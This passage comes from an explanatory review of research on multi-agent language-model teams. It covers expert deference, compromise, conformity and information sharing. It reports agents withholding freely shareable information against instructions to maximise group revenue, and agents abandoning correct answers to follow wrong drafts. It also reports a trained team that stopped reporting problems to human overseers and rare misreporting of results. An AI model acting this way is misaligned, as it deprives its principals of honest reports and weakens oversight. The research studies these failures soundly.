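| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

When agents could discuss the task, dividing the information among them lowered the score by 34 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 5 for GPT-4.1-mini, which struggled with these tasks even when every agent knew everything. On the simpler menu tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.6 alone with all the information but 12.1 when two agents each had part of it. GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 and 95.6 on the same tasks, so some models can pool simple information almost perfectly.

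Discussion itself helped in the job tasks. In one case, a single agent with all the information worked out that a plan would take someone seven hours when only six were available, but submitted it anyway. In the team version, the agents checked proposals against their own limits and rejected those that exceeded them.

In some runs, the agents could use a program that calculated the best plan from their current estimate of everyone's resources. If the program produced a good plan, the agent using it had received enough information. With GPT-5.1 on the job tasks, the program's last plan would have scored 96.7 on average, but the teams never adopted that plan exactly and scored 76.1. Their messages had conveyed enough information, and the teams went wrong later. With Qwen3-Next-80B on the simpler menu tasks, the program's plans would have scored only 42.3. The agents' estimates were already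 wrong, either because the messages had left out too much or because the agents had misread them.

Estimation errors explain little of the overall loss. Wang and colleagues counted how often agents overestimated how much of an ingredient they had. On the simpler menu tasks, these errors accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much worse teams did than a single agent with full information. GPT-5.1 overestimated more than a third of the quantities on those tasks and still came close to the best possible menus, which is possible because overestimating an ingredient does no harm if no dish on the menu needs it.

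## Why do teams make poor use of a good message once it arrives?

A team can share all the information it needs and still make a poor decision. In the job-planning tasks of Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 agents shared enough information for a nearly perfect plan and then adopted a worse one. Such failures seem to be common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the communication failures in 456 recorded runs. The most common problem, in 186 runs, was that agents contributed little or nothing. In 156 runs, agents accepted weak reasoning without challenge or made poor use of strong evidence, whereas an agent failed to pass on relevant information clearly in only 29. This last comparison is rough, because a missing fact is harder to notice in a transcript than a poor reply.

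### One expert among four

Pappu and colleagues studied how teams use the messages they receive, with exercises that psychologists have long used on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew that has crash-landed on the moon ranks 15 items by how much they would help it survive. Lost at Sea is the same exercise, set after a fire on a yacht. The error score adds up how far each item is from its place in an official ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard, so an item ranked third that belongs in first adds 2. Student Body President is a hidden profile in which the team ranks four election candidates.

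Each team had four agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the similarly small Claude 3.5 Haiku, or a mix of the two. One agent, the expert, received the official reasoning about every item. In one condition, the team didn't know who the expert was. In the other, all four agents learned who the expert was before the discussion and were instructed to start from the expert's complete ranking, change an item only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. In both conditions, the agents talked for four rounds and then voted.

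| Error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Pappu and colleagues divide a team's loss into two parts:

loss = (error with expert not named − error with expert named) + (error with expert named − expert's own error)

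The team's loss has two parts. The first comes from not knowing who the expert is, and the second comes from not using an expert the team knows about. On the moon task, the loss of 10.1 splits into −0.3 and 10.4, so naming the expert didn't help at all. On the sea task, it splits into 1.2 and 9.2. Naming the expert helped more on the election task, where it removed 1.5 of the 3.5.

The teams of four experts went through the same four rounds and the same vote, and did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself wasn't the problem. Teams did worse when three of the four agents lacked the expert's knowledge.

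In another version, the researchers divided the expert knowledge among the four agents and compared the team with a single agent that had all of it, a stricter standard than the team's best member. On the election task, when the agents knew who was informed about which candidate, the team's error was 17% higher than the single agent's, with a standard error of 18 percentage points. These teams may have lost nothing, so the failure isn't universal.

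### Splitting the difference

In one discussion of the moon task, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heating unit up to seventh place. The expert refused because the crew would be on the light side of the moon and spacesuits regulate temperature. Another agent said the expert had raised valid points but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Taking the midpoint makes less sense when one person knows the answer than when people are bargaining over what they want, where it is often fair. Suppose an expert correctly ranks an item 13th and the others rank it fifth. The midpoint puts it ninth, which adds 4 to the ranking's error.

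To see how often this happened, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the agents' behaviour in about 30 conversations per task in which the expert was named. Two people checked a sample of 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. The table gives the correlation between each behaviour and the gap between the team and its expert. A positive number means teams with more of the behaviour did worse.

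| Behaviour | Moon | Sea | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts adopt the expert's view | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-experts propose a middle position | +0.55 | +0.18 | +0.69 |
| The expert gives way | +0.58 | +0.16 | +0.61 |
| The expert holds firm | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.57 |

None of the correlations for Lost at Sea is statistically significant, and the one for an expert who holds firm has the opposite sign. The strong correlations on the other two tasks don't prove that compromise causes the loss. When the non-experts' initial answers are far from the expert's, they have more to compromise about and must change their answers more to match the expert's, so the initial disagreement could cause both the compromises and the larger gap.

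Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Pappu and colleagues used software to search for instructions that would make teams follow the expert more closely on the moon task. The search settled on telling agents that copying the expert's ranking exactly was the safest strategy. This cut the average error from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the expert's own 13.6. They stress that the team still did worse than its expert, but the improvement also suggests that much of the loss came from agents adjusting a ranking they should have left alone. The instruction has limited practical use, because someone has to know who the expert is, and a team that copies its expert adds little to what the expert could do alone.

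Agents can also move toward the group even when explicitly told that agreement isn't the goal. Fortuna and Bertalanič reproduce an estimation problem in which one agent started closer to the right answer than its teammates. By the third round it had divided its own correct result by ten to match the majority, which increased the team's error.

### More voices, and a hostile one

Teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two agents to four and eight. The correlation between team size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the three tasks, and it was statistically significant on each task whether or not the team knew who the expert was.

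Simple averaging would produce the same pattern. If every non-expert misplaces an item by d positions in the same direction, and the team takes the mean of its n members' rankings, the error on that item is

d × (n − 1) / n

This is half of d in a team of two, three quarters in a team of four and seven eighths in a team of eight. Every team had one expert, so the larger teams had a smaller share of experts. The experiment therefore shows what happens when non-experts are added to a team with one expert. Testing the effect of size alone would require adding experts in proportion.

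Compromise may help protect a team from bad advice. In a further test, where no agent had expert information, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The teams did almost as well as teams without a saboteur. Pappu and colleagues suggest that averaging diluted the bad advice just as it dilutes good advice.

The test had only three runs per condition, and it doesn't show whether the team resisted the saboteur because of dilution or, more simply, because language models know enough about survival to reject a ranking that puts oxygen last. A saboteur would be harder to resist if it made small, plausible mistakes or if the experimenters had introduced it as the team's expert.

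### What the headline figures measure

Pappu and colleagues found shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% on the five benchmarks in teams that didn't know who the expert was, but they conclude that these shortfalls occur even when teams do know.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At-least-one-correct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
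| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The largest shortfall is 41.1%, on Humanity's Last Exam ((47.5 − 28) / 47.5). For teams that knew who the expert was, the same calculation gives 24.2%, the largest of their shortfalls across the five benchmarks. Their smallest is 3.7%.

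The correction also changes the explanation for the teams' losses. When teams were not told who the expert was, they fell short of the bound by a total of 65.4 percentage points across the five benchmarks. Naming the expert recovered 36 of those points, or 55%, so most of the loss came from not knowing whom to follow. The claim that teams mainly fail to use experts they have already identified holds for the two survival tasks, but not for the benchmarks as a whole.

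The teams that knew who the expert was beat their strongest model on four benchmarks and came within half a point of it on the fifth. On any one benchmark, even a lead of seven or eight points could be due to chance.

These wins don't show that discussion made the teams more capable, because the teams received a very strong hint and the best single model did not. The researchers used the correct answers to name whichever agent did best on each question as the expert, so a team that always copied the expert would have reached the at-least-one-correct bound. On GPQA Diamond, the team fell 5.8 points short of that bound because it didn't follow the hint consistently. On SimpleQA, it fell 2.3 points short, even though the instructions described the expert's answer as known to be correct.

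Without the hint, no team beat its best member. These results are the better guide to practice because a real team doesn't have an answer key.

Pappu and colleagues also contrast their teams with human ones, which according to earlier research match their expert once they know who it is, but they didn't test people themselves. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which people and language models discussed a logic puzzle under the same chat rules. The model groups followed the majority more than the human groups did, used less of what only one member had contributed, and settled on an answer earlier. Even so, discussion improved the model groups' answers on average in most runs.

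### Is agreeableness training to blame?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to be helpful, partly by rewarding answers that people like. Pappu and colleagues suggest that this may make models agreeable and so inclined to compromise. They didn't test this hypothesis, but they point out that a test would compare versions of a model with and without the extra training.

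Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, made such a comparison for a related behaviour. They gave small models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, together with arguments from three other models that all favoured the same wrong option. They tested four model families with three ways of presenting the arguments, and in 10 of the 12 comparisons, the versions without the extra training gave up the right answer at least as often as the trained versions. For one of the presentations, Qwen gave up the right answer 92% of the time without the training and 38% with it.

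In these models, then, the extra training isn't the main cause of giving in to others. This makes the agreeableness hypothesis less likely but doesn't refute it, because giving in to three colleagues who all agree is different from proposing a midpoint between oneself and an expert. The models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in the main experiment they had to name an option immediately, without reasoning first.

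### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

When a group discussion contains many messages, it is hard to tell which of them changed an agent's mind. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem to one message and one listener in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. A first agent drafts an answer with its reasoning. A second agent receives the draft and all the evidence it needs, such as the relevant passages or the layout of a database, and gives the final answer.

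The researchers first had the second agent answer three times from the evidence alone. If it was right at least twice, they counted it as able to answer without help. Then they showed it the draft. Five models served as the second agent on five benchmarks, and the drafts contained the first agent's natural mistakes.

The second agent abandoned a right answer in 297 of 2,667 cases, or 11.1%. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries, although the instructions for that task warned that the draft might be wrong. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers checked, the new answer was the same wrong answer as the draft's. If the drafts had merely confused the second agent, its new errors would have been more varied.

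The overall rate understates the danger of a wrong draft, because it includes cases where the draft was right. In a separate test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the researchers used only wrong drafts and questions the second agent could answer. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer 27% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 16% and Kimi K2.6 4%. Without a draft, the rate was between 0% and 2%.

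A model can cite the evidence for the right answer and still follow a wrong draft. In one case, the question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the United States. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly by itself. After reading a draft that named Wang, it repeated both facts, remarked that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and chose Wang anyway "for consistency". When two of the stronger models gave up a right answer, they nearly always cited the relevant evidence first.

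Several obvious remedies showed no clear benefit. It made no detectable difference whether the draft was labeled as coming from a teammate, an unverified tool or nobody. Neither telling the agent to put the evidence before the draft nor letting it commit to its own answer first clearly helped.

Deleting the drafts isn't a solution either, because they also led to many correct answers that would otherwise have been wrong. When the second agent had its own evidence, the help and harm from the drafts almost cancelled out, with an average effect of −0.6 points (margin −4.1 to +3.3). A more accurate first agent writes fewer wrong drafts, but those can still mislead the second agent.

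### Do listeners weigh reasons or conclusions?

Gong and colleagues altered the drafts to find out what the second agent was responding to. In the main version of the experiment, another model changed right drafts to wrong ones and vice versa. On HotpotQA, corrupting right drafts lowered the second agent's accuracy by 35.9 percentage points, and correcting wrong ones raised it by 22.7. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that combine several passages, accuracy fell by 39.4 points and rose by 42.2, respectively.

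These effects are large, but they can't be attributed to the changed answers alone. The model that edited the drafts also rewrote their reasoning to fit the new answer, and kept only about 60% of the wording on these two benchmarks. A listener that carefully weighed the arguments might also have changed its answer.

A second version comes much closer to changing only the conclusion. The editor altered just the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, so the draft argued for the right answer but ended with a wrong one. The table shows how often this made the second agent switch to a wrong answer on questions it could answer correctly by itself.

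| Second agent | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

On the two sets of questions, the agents switched to the draft's stated answer in 49 of 392 cases, or one in eight, against the draft's own reasoning, the evidence and their own earlier conclusions. An unsupported conclusion can therefore persuade an agent, but it usually didn't, and on database queries it almost never did. Kimi K2.6 was barely affected on any task, and its few switches could be chance.

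The second agent can also take useful reasoning from a draft with a wrong conclusion. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6's drafts helped the second agent on 22 questions even though they ended in a wrong answer. In 86% of these cases, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the second agent apparently picked it out.

The experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo also suggest that both the quality of the reasons and the conclusion itself influence a model. When three named colleagues argued persuasively for a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave up its right answer on 76% of questions, compared with 30% when their arguments were deliberately weak. Three persuasive arguments without names changed the answer on 36% of questions, and adding a line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%.

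How the arguments reached the model also mattered. When the researchers inserted the same weak arguments as if they were the model's own earlier output, it gave up the right answer on 93% of questions. A wrong idea may be harder to correct when it is in an agent's own record than when it comes from another agent.

Dissent protected this model well. When one of the three colleagues argued for the right answer, the rate fell from 76% to 5%. A colleague who stated the right answer without giving reasons had 80% to 90% of that effect. Since the model could already answer these questions correctly, a sign that its colleagues didn't all agree may have been enough.

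Other models are harder to protect from conforming to a wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) covers 12 models whose colleagues gave wrong answers, with or without a correct ally. When the models answered without reasoning first, five of the 12 conformed more often with one ally than with none. Larger models benefited from a single ally, while smaller ones mostly stuck with the wrong answer until the correct side had a majority. A lone expert in a team of small models may therefore have little influence, whatever it writes.

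### Recognising a right answer

Unless someone tells a team which member is the expert, the team has to recognise good reasoning for itself. How hard this is depends on the subject. Members can check a step in a proof, but often have no way to check a claim about an obscure fact. Psychologists use the term demonstrability for how easily a member with the right answer can show the others that it is right.

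Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, measured both how often teams produced a right answer and how often they chose one. Teams of three models first used practice problems to work out how to organise their discussions. Each team then produced several solutions to a new problem, and one member chose among them. On three sets of knowledge and logic questions, at least one solution was right 87.9% of the time, but the final choice was right only 72.8% of the time, so in about 15% of cases the team had a right solution and chose a wrong one.

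On mathematics and physics, the loss was smaller, from 75.2% to 66.7%. The final score was well above the best member's 48.8%. It was also above the 59.0% of problems that at least one member had solved alone, so the discussion itself produced some right answers. In one problem, all three models were wrong at the start. The first found the right method but miscounted, the second corrected the count, and the third checked it.

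The researchers then showed ten other models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and counted how often they picked the right one. The easier it was to pick the right solution on a benchmark, the more the team tended to gain over its best member, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight benchmarks. One team handled the five mathematics and physics benchmarks and another handled the other three, so some of this pattern may come from differences between the teams. The result could still help explain why the same kind of discussion can lead a team to accept a correct proof but reject a correct fact.

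### Equally good questions, worse answers

*The Cost of Coordination*, a University of California study, tested agents on situation puzzles, where they have to get information by asking for it. Solvers hear a strange scene and question a host who knows the full story until they can explain it. The study compared single ChatGPT-4o agents with teams of two, and gave some of them twice as much time as others. The sample was 82 sessions or solvers.

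The teams' questions were as good as the single agents' and covered a broader range of topics, but the teams' solutions were significantly less accurate. The quality of the questions therefore can't explain the difference.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to examine why teams scored lower than single agents. They linked 47% of the gap to teams asking the host fewer questions. Teams asked fewer because teammates spent part of their time talking to each other.

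The number and quality of the questions did not account for the other 53%. The researchers think the teams had trouble combining the host's answers into one story. That fits the other experiments on how agents receive messages, but here it is an interpretation of the remainder, which could include anything the analysis didn't measure.

Doubling the time didn't close the gap between single agents and teams. Both asked proportionally more questions, so the ratio stayed the same.

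## Why do some capable agents withhold information that would help the team?

An agent can have the right fact, receive a clear request for it and still not send it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game built to measure how often this happens when an agent loses nothing by sharing.

Ten copies of one model play employees of an invented company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with ten that nobody else has. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces drawn at random. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, with no limit or penalty. A public directory lists who has what, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy.

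An agent earns $10,000 for each completed task it submits. Agents earn nothing directly by helping each other, but they lose nothing either. Their instructions are to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

The researchers compare the models with a simple policy: ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent following this policy asks in one round and submits in the next, when it also receives two new tasks. Each pair of tasks therefore takes two rounds, which gives

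10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks

In simulations the policy completed 204 tasks on average, slightly more than 200 because the pieces gradually spread among the agents. Yadav and colleagues call 204 the ceiling, but their rules seem to allow a higher score. If every agent sent all ten of its pieces to everyone in the first round, each could submit both of its tasks in all 19 remaining rounds, for a total of 380. No model came near 380, so 204 is still useful for comparison.

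### Eight models, one striking pair

Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 79% of the ceiling, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. It also persisted in longer games and in games with 20 agents, where o3 reached 18% of the corresponding ceiling and o3-mini 47%.

Agents running on o3 answered about 60% of the requests they received. At that rate, an agent that must request all four pieces of a task gets them all on the first try only about 13% of the time.

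Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. They measured capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of 0.16 with the number of completed tasks. With only eight models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.8, so stronger models might usually cooperate better or usually cooperate worse. The reversal in the paper's title is based mainly on o3 and o3-mini.

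### Failing to answer and failing to ask

A low score can mean that agents don't answer requests, or that they don't make the right ones. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece of information on the agents' behalf, and the agents decided whether to reply. In the other, the agents made the requests and software answered each one truthfully.

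| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

With automatic replies, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling, so it could clearly work out what it needed, ask for it and submit the result. With automatic requests it stayed at 15%, so clearer requests wouldn't have helped the o3 team much. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem. It reached 86% when it only had to answer requests and submit tasks, but 26% when it had to make the requests, so colleagues more willing to share wouldn't have helped its team.

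When the software made the requests, o3-mini reached 17%, hardly more than o3. The two models are thus almost equally bad by the researchers' own measure of cooperation, which makes it harder to contrast a capable but uncooperative o3 with a weaker but cooperative o3-mini.

It is also strange that o3-mini did much worse with automatic requests than in the normal game, since having software ask for the right pieces should help. Its agents answered 77% of requests, down from 95%, and submitted only 61% of the tasks they had all the pieces for, also down from 95%. Withholding can't explain the drop in submissions, because the agents already had every piece they needed for those tasks. Perhaps the software's requests, repeated every round, distracted the agents from everything else.

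The same doubt applies to o3, which submitted only 43% of its ready tasks in this version but all of them when the software handled replies. Submitting every ready task would have raised its completed total from 31 to roughly 73. That is still far below 204, so missing replies account for much of the shortfall, but the 15% also reflects o3's failure to submit tasks that were ready.

### Bargaining over something free

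Each turn, the agents also wrote "private thoughts" that the others couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases such as "withhold", "bargaining chip" and "secure what I need first". Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One of o3's notes called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

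Bargaining works especially badly in a team of identical agents. If two agents each wait for the other to send something first, neither gets anything. Gemini-2.5-Pro's notes describe the opposite approach of answering other agents' requests first to build goodwill.

The researchers argue that an agent gains nothing by withholding information, since its pay doesn't depend on what it sends. That is true of a single exchange, but over 20 rounds an agent might hope to trade one piece of information for another. The prompt also showed a board with every agent's earnings, which may have made the game look like a competition. By contrast, partners in the mazes, where o3 wrote helpful opening messages, shared a single score. These differences could help explain why agents withheld information, though they don't excuse ignoring an instruction to maximise the group's revenue.

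Some of the withholding may come from a misunderstanding. One of o3's notes reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But senders always keep their copies. The published example prompt doesn't mention this, and it tells agents to "transfer" information, which sounds like giving it away. An attentive agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent were still on its list. Still, the note fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that the failures came from strategic choices rather than misunderstanding.

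The notes are weak evidence of cause for other reasons too. The required format has an agent list its actions before explaining its strategy, so a note may be a justification rather than the reasoning that led to the action. A search for phrases can also miscount, since "leverage" can simply mean "use". o3-mini used withholding language in only 0.1% of its notes, yet did almost as badly as o3 with automated requests. The average scores listed with the notes match the main results for o3 but differ greatly for o3-mini and several other models, so the notes probably come partly from other games.

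### A protocol, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a three-line protocol with instructions to request everything the agent needed, send what others requested and submit tasks immediately. The second was a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information an agent sent. The third was to hide the earnings board.

| Tasks completed | No remedy | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden board |
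|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which suggests that its agents could share when paid to, but they answered only slightly more requests, 69% instead of 60%. The share of their own ready tasks that they submitted rose more, from 45% to 77%, although the bonus didn't reward that. The bonus is also larger than it sounds, because a $10,000 task needs four pieces and the payments for sharing them could total $4,000.

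The protocol costs nothing and helped every model at least a little. Yadav and colleagues see it as a remedy for agents that don't know how to carry out the task, and the bonus as a remedy for agents that don't cooperate, but the results don't fully fit this division. GPT-5-mini did very well when the software replied for it, which suggests that its problem was cooperation, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. This may be partly because the protocol explicitly tells agents to answer requests.

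Hiding the earnings board seemed to help several models, but the researchers also removed the public system messages and each agent's earlier private notes. Any of the three changes could have caused the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do worse, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Silence among 40 searchers

In the company game, agents fail to answer direct requests. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents report without being asked. Forty agents looked for a hidden combination, such as the settings that make a piece of aircraft software fail. Each round, they tested possible elements of the combination and could tell a fixed number of neighbours what they had found. A negative result is valuable because it rules out every combination containing the tested element.

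The search gets harder as it goes on, because each surviving candidate branches into two longer ones. For the wrong candidates to become fewer, reports from neighbours have to remove them faster than they double:

2 × (1 − q)ᵈ < 1

Here d is the number of neighbours, and q is the share of an agent's wrong candidates that one neighbour's report removes. If q is 10%, an agent needs at least seven neighbours. If the neighbours report only half of their results, q falls to about 5%, and the agent needs 14.

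The researchers compared teams whose results went out automatically with teams whose agents chose what to report. The last two columns give the number of neighbours needed on the simplest of three tasks.

| Model | Positive results reported | Negative results reported | Neighbours needed, automatic reports | Neighbours needed, chosen reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66% | 52% | 6.6 | 12.8 |
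| Qwen3.5-9B | 50% | 36% | 6.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 73% | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 84% | 6.9 | 7.1 |

The less a model's agents reported, the more neighbours they needed compared with automatic reporting (r = −0.91, based on only four models). The larger Qwen model withheld more than the smaller one, but GPT-6 Luna, the newest model, withheld the least, so there is no simple link between capability and withholding here.

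The prompt explicitly allowed these agents to keep results to themselves or even to misreport them, so withholding wasn't disobedience. Misreporting was rare, at about 1% or less. Selfishness doesn't seem to explain the withholding, because the share of results agents reported hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues told them to pursue their own success instead of the team's. The agents may not have considered who could use a negative result.

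Longer reasoning didn't make GPT-6 Luna's teams search better. They needed at least as many neighbours as before, even though individual agents completed the search at least as often. This was because the agents converged on the same promising elements, not because they withheld information. On the aircraft software task, the number of different elements they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3.

### When contributing has a price

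Research on public-goods games is often cited as evidence that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In these games, players can keep their money or pay into a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and multiplied the pool by 1.6. If all seven share one pool, a player gets back only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes. All the players earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does, but each can earn even more by keeping its own tokens while the others contribute.

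Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini's contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

A comparison within one model is more informative than one between models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. In one five-step example, the last step in the model's plan was to ensure self-interest. Other models reacted differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, contributed in 99 of 100 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it.

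Unlike the company game, these experiments require players to give something up when they contribute, and nobody told the agents in Guzman Piedrahita's game to pursue a common goal. A model that keeps its tokens may be solving the problem as stated. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes the evidence on reasoning models as mixed and proposes that better reasoning moves behaviour towards the stated incentives. That would explain the public-goods results and why Gemini-2.5-Pro shared so readily when the stated goal was group revenue, but it doesn't explain o3's behaviour.

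Newer models also differ in how closely they follow their own incentives. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), agents chose between earning a reward for themselves and paying to discover a danger that threatened another agent. One version varied the helper's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when it would lose slightly by helping, and always helped when it would gain slightly. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions where helping meant a loss, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, though all three models understood the payoffs perfectly.

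However, Fable 5's generosity depended on the set-up. In the full game, where its partner was another agent instead of a script, it looked for the danger in 56% of episodes when there was no fee and only 6% when there was a modest one. Even without a fee, looking meant giving up its own reward, whereas o3 failed to give help that required no such sacrifice.

Who the partner is can also matter. According to *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol valued a partner's credits as highly as its own when the partner was described as a copy of it or as having similar goals, and less highly otherwise.

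### Do the newest models still do this?

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of models from late 2026, covers the related skill of getting information out of a teammate. It placed 19 models in small teams where a teammate had the deciding fact but didn't realise it mattered, and counted only tasks that the model could solve alone with all the facts. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 88% of these tests, compared with 30% for the open-weight models. More capable models generally did better across all eight teamwork skills in the study, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a correlation based on eight models from 2025.

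When models failed to find out what a teammate knew, they usually hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Related tests of helping without being asked show the same pattern. Wu and colleagues studied six models more closely and found that in 88 of 91 failures, the model had never noticed the need. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs.

In one of these tests, a supplier announced a price rise while a colleague with a large planned order was on leave. GPT-6 Astra found the colleague's order and placed it before the price rose, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. In another test, a patient with a latex allergy was on a colleague's surgery list. Opus checked the list and Astra didn't, so neither model was consistently unhelpful.

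This makes it less likely that the newest models would fail the company game as badly as o3 did, but they still could, because an agent can be good at asking for facts and bad at giving them, as o3 was.

Training can make agents share more, though the effects so far are modest. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), training raised the proportion of private information that Qwen3-8B disclosed from 68.5% to 74.3%. The proportion of failures that involved withholding barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) rewarded whole teams for their joint results, and the agents offered each other more help as training went on. They also became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, perhaps because the training did not reward them for telling anyone outside the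 team.

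## When does a team of better agents lose to a team of more varied ones?

Agents can share everything they know and still fail as a team if they all make the same mistakes. A team of slightly weaker agents that make different mistakes may then beat them.

Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the majority decides. The team is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

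0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422 + 0.422 = 0.844

Three other agents are each right 80% of the time but always get the same questions wrong. Their votes are unanimous, so the team is also right 80% of the time and loses to the team of weaker agents, which is right 84.4% of the time.

This result needs each agent to be right more than half the time. A vote among three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time. The weaker team's mistakes also have to be largely independent. Suppose the three 75% agents act as one on a share c of the questions and err independently on the rest. Their vote is then right with probability

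0.75c + 0.844(1 − c)

which falls below 80% once c exceeds about 0.47. If the stronger agents also erred independently, they would reach 89.6% and win easily.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

A standard formula converts the overlap between agents into an effective team size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, ρ averaged 0.78 for copies of the same model, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.3 independent agents. Mixing models helps only a little. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), also by Fortuna and Bertalanič, teams of up to 30 agents from three model families were equivalent to fewer than three independent agents.

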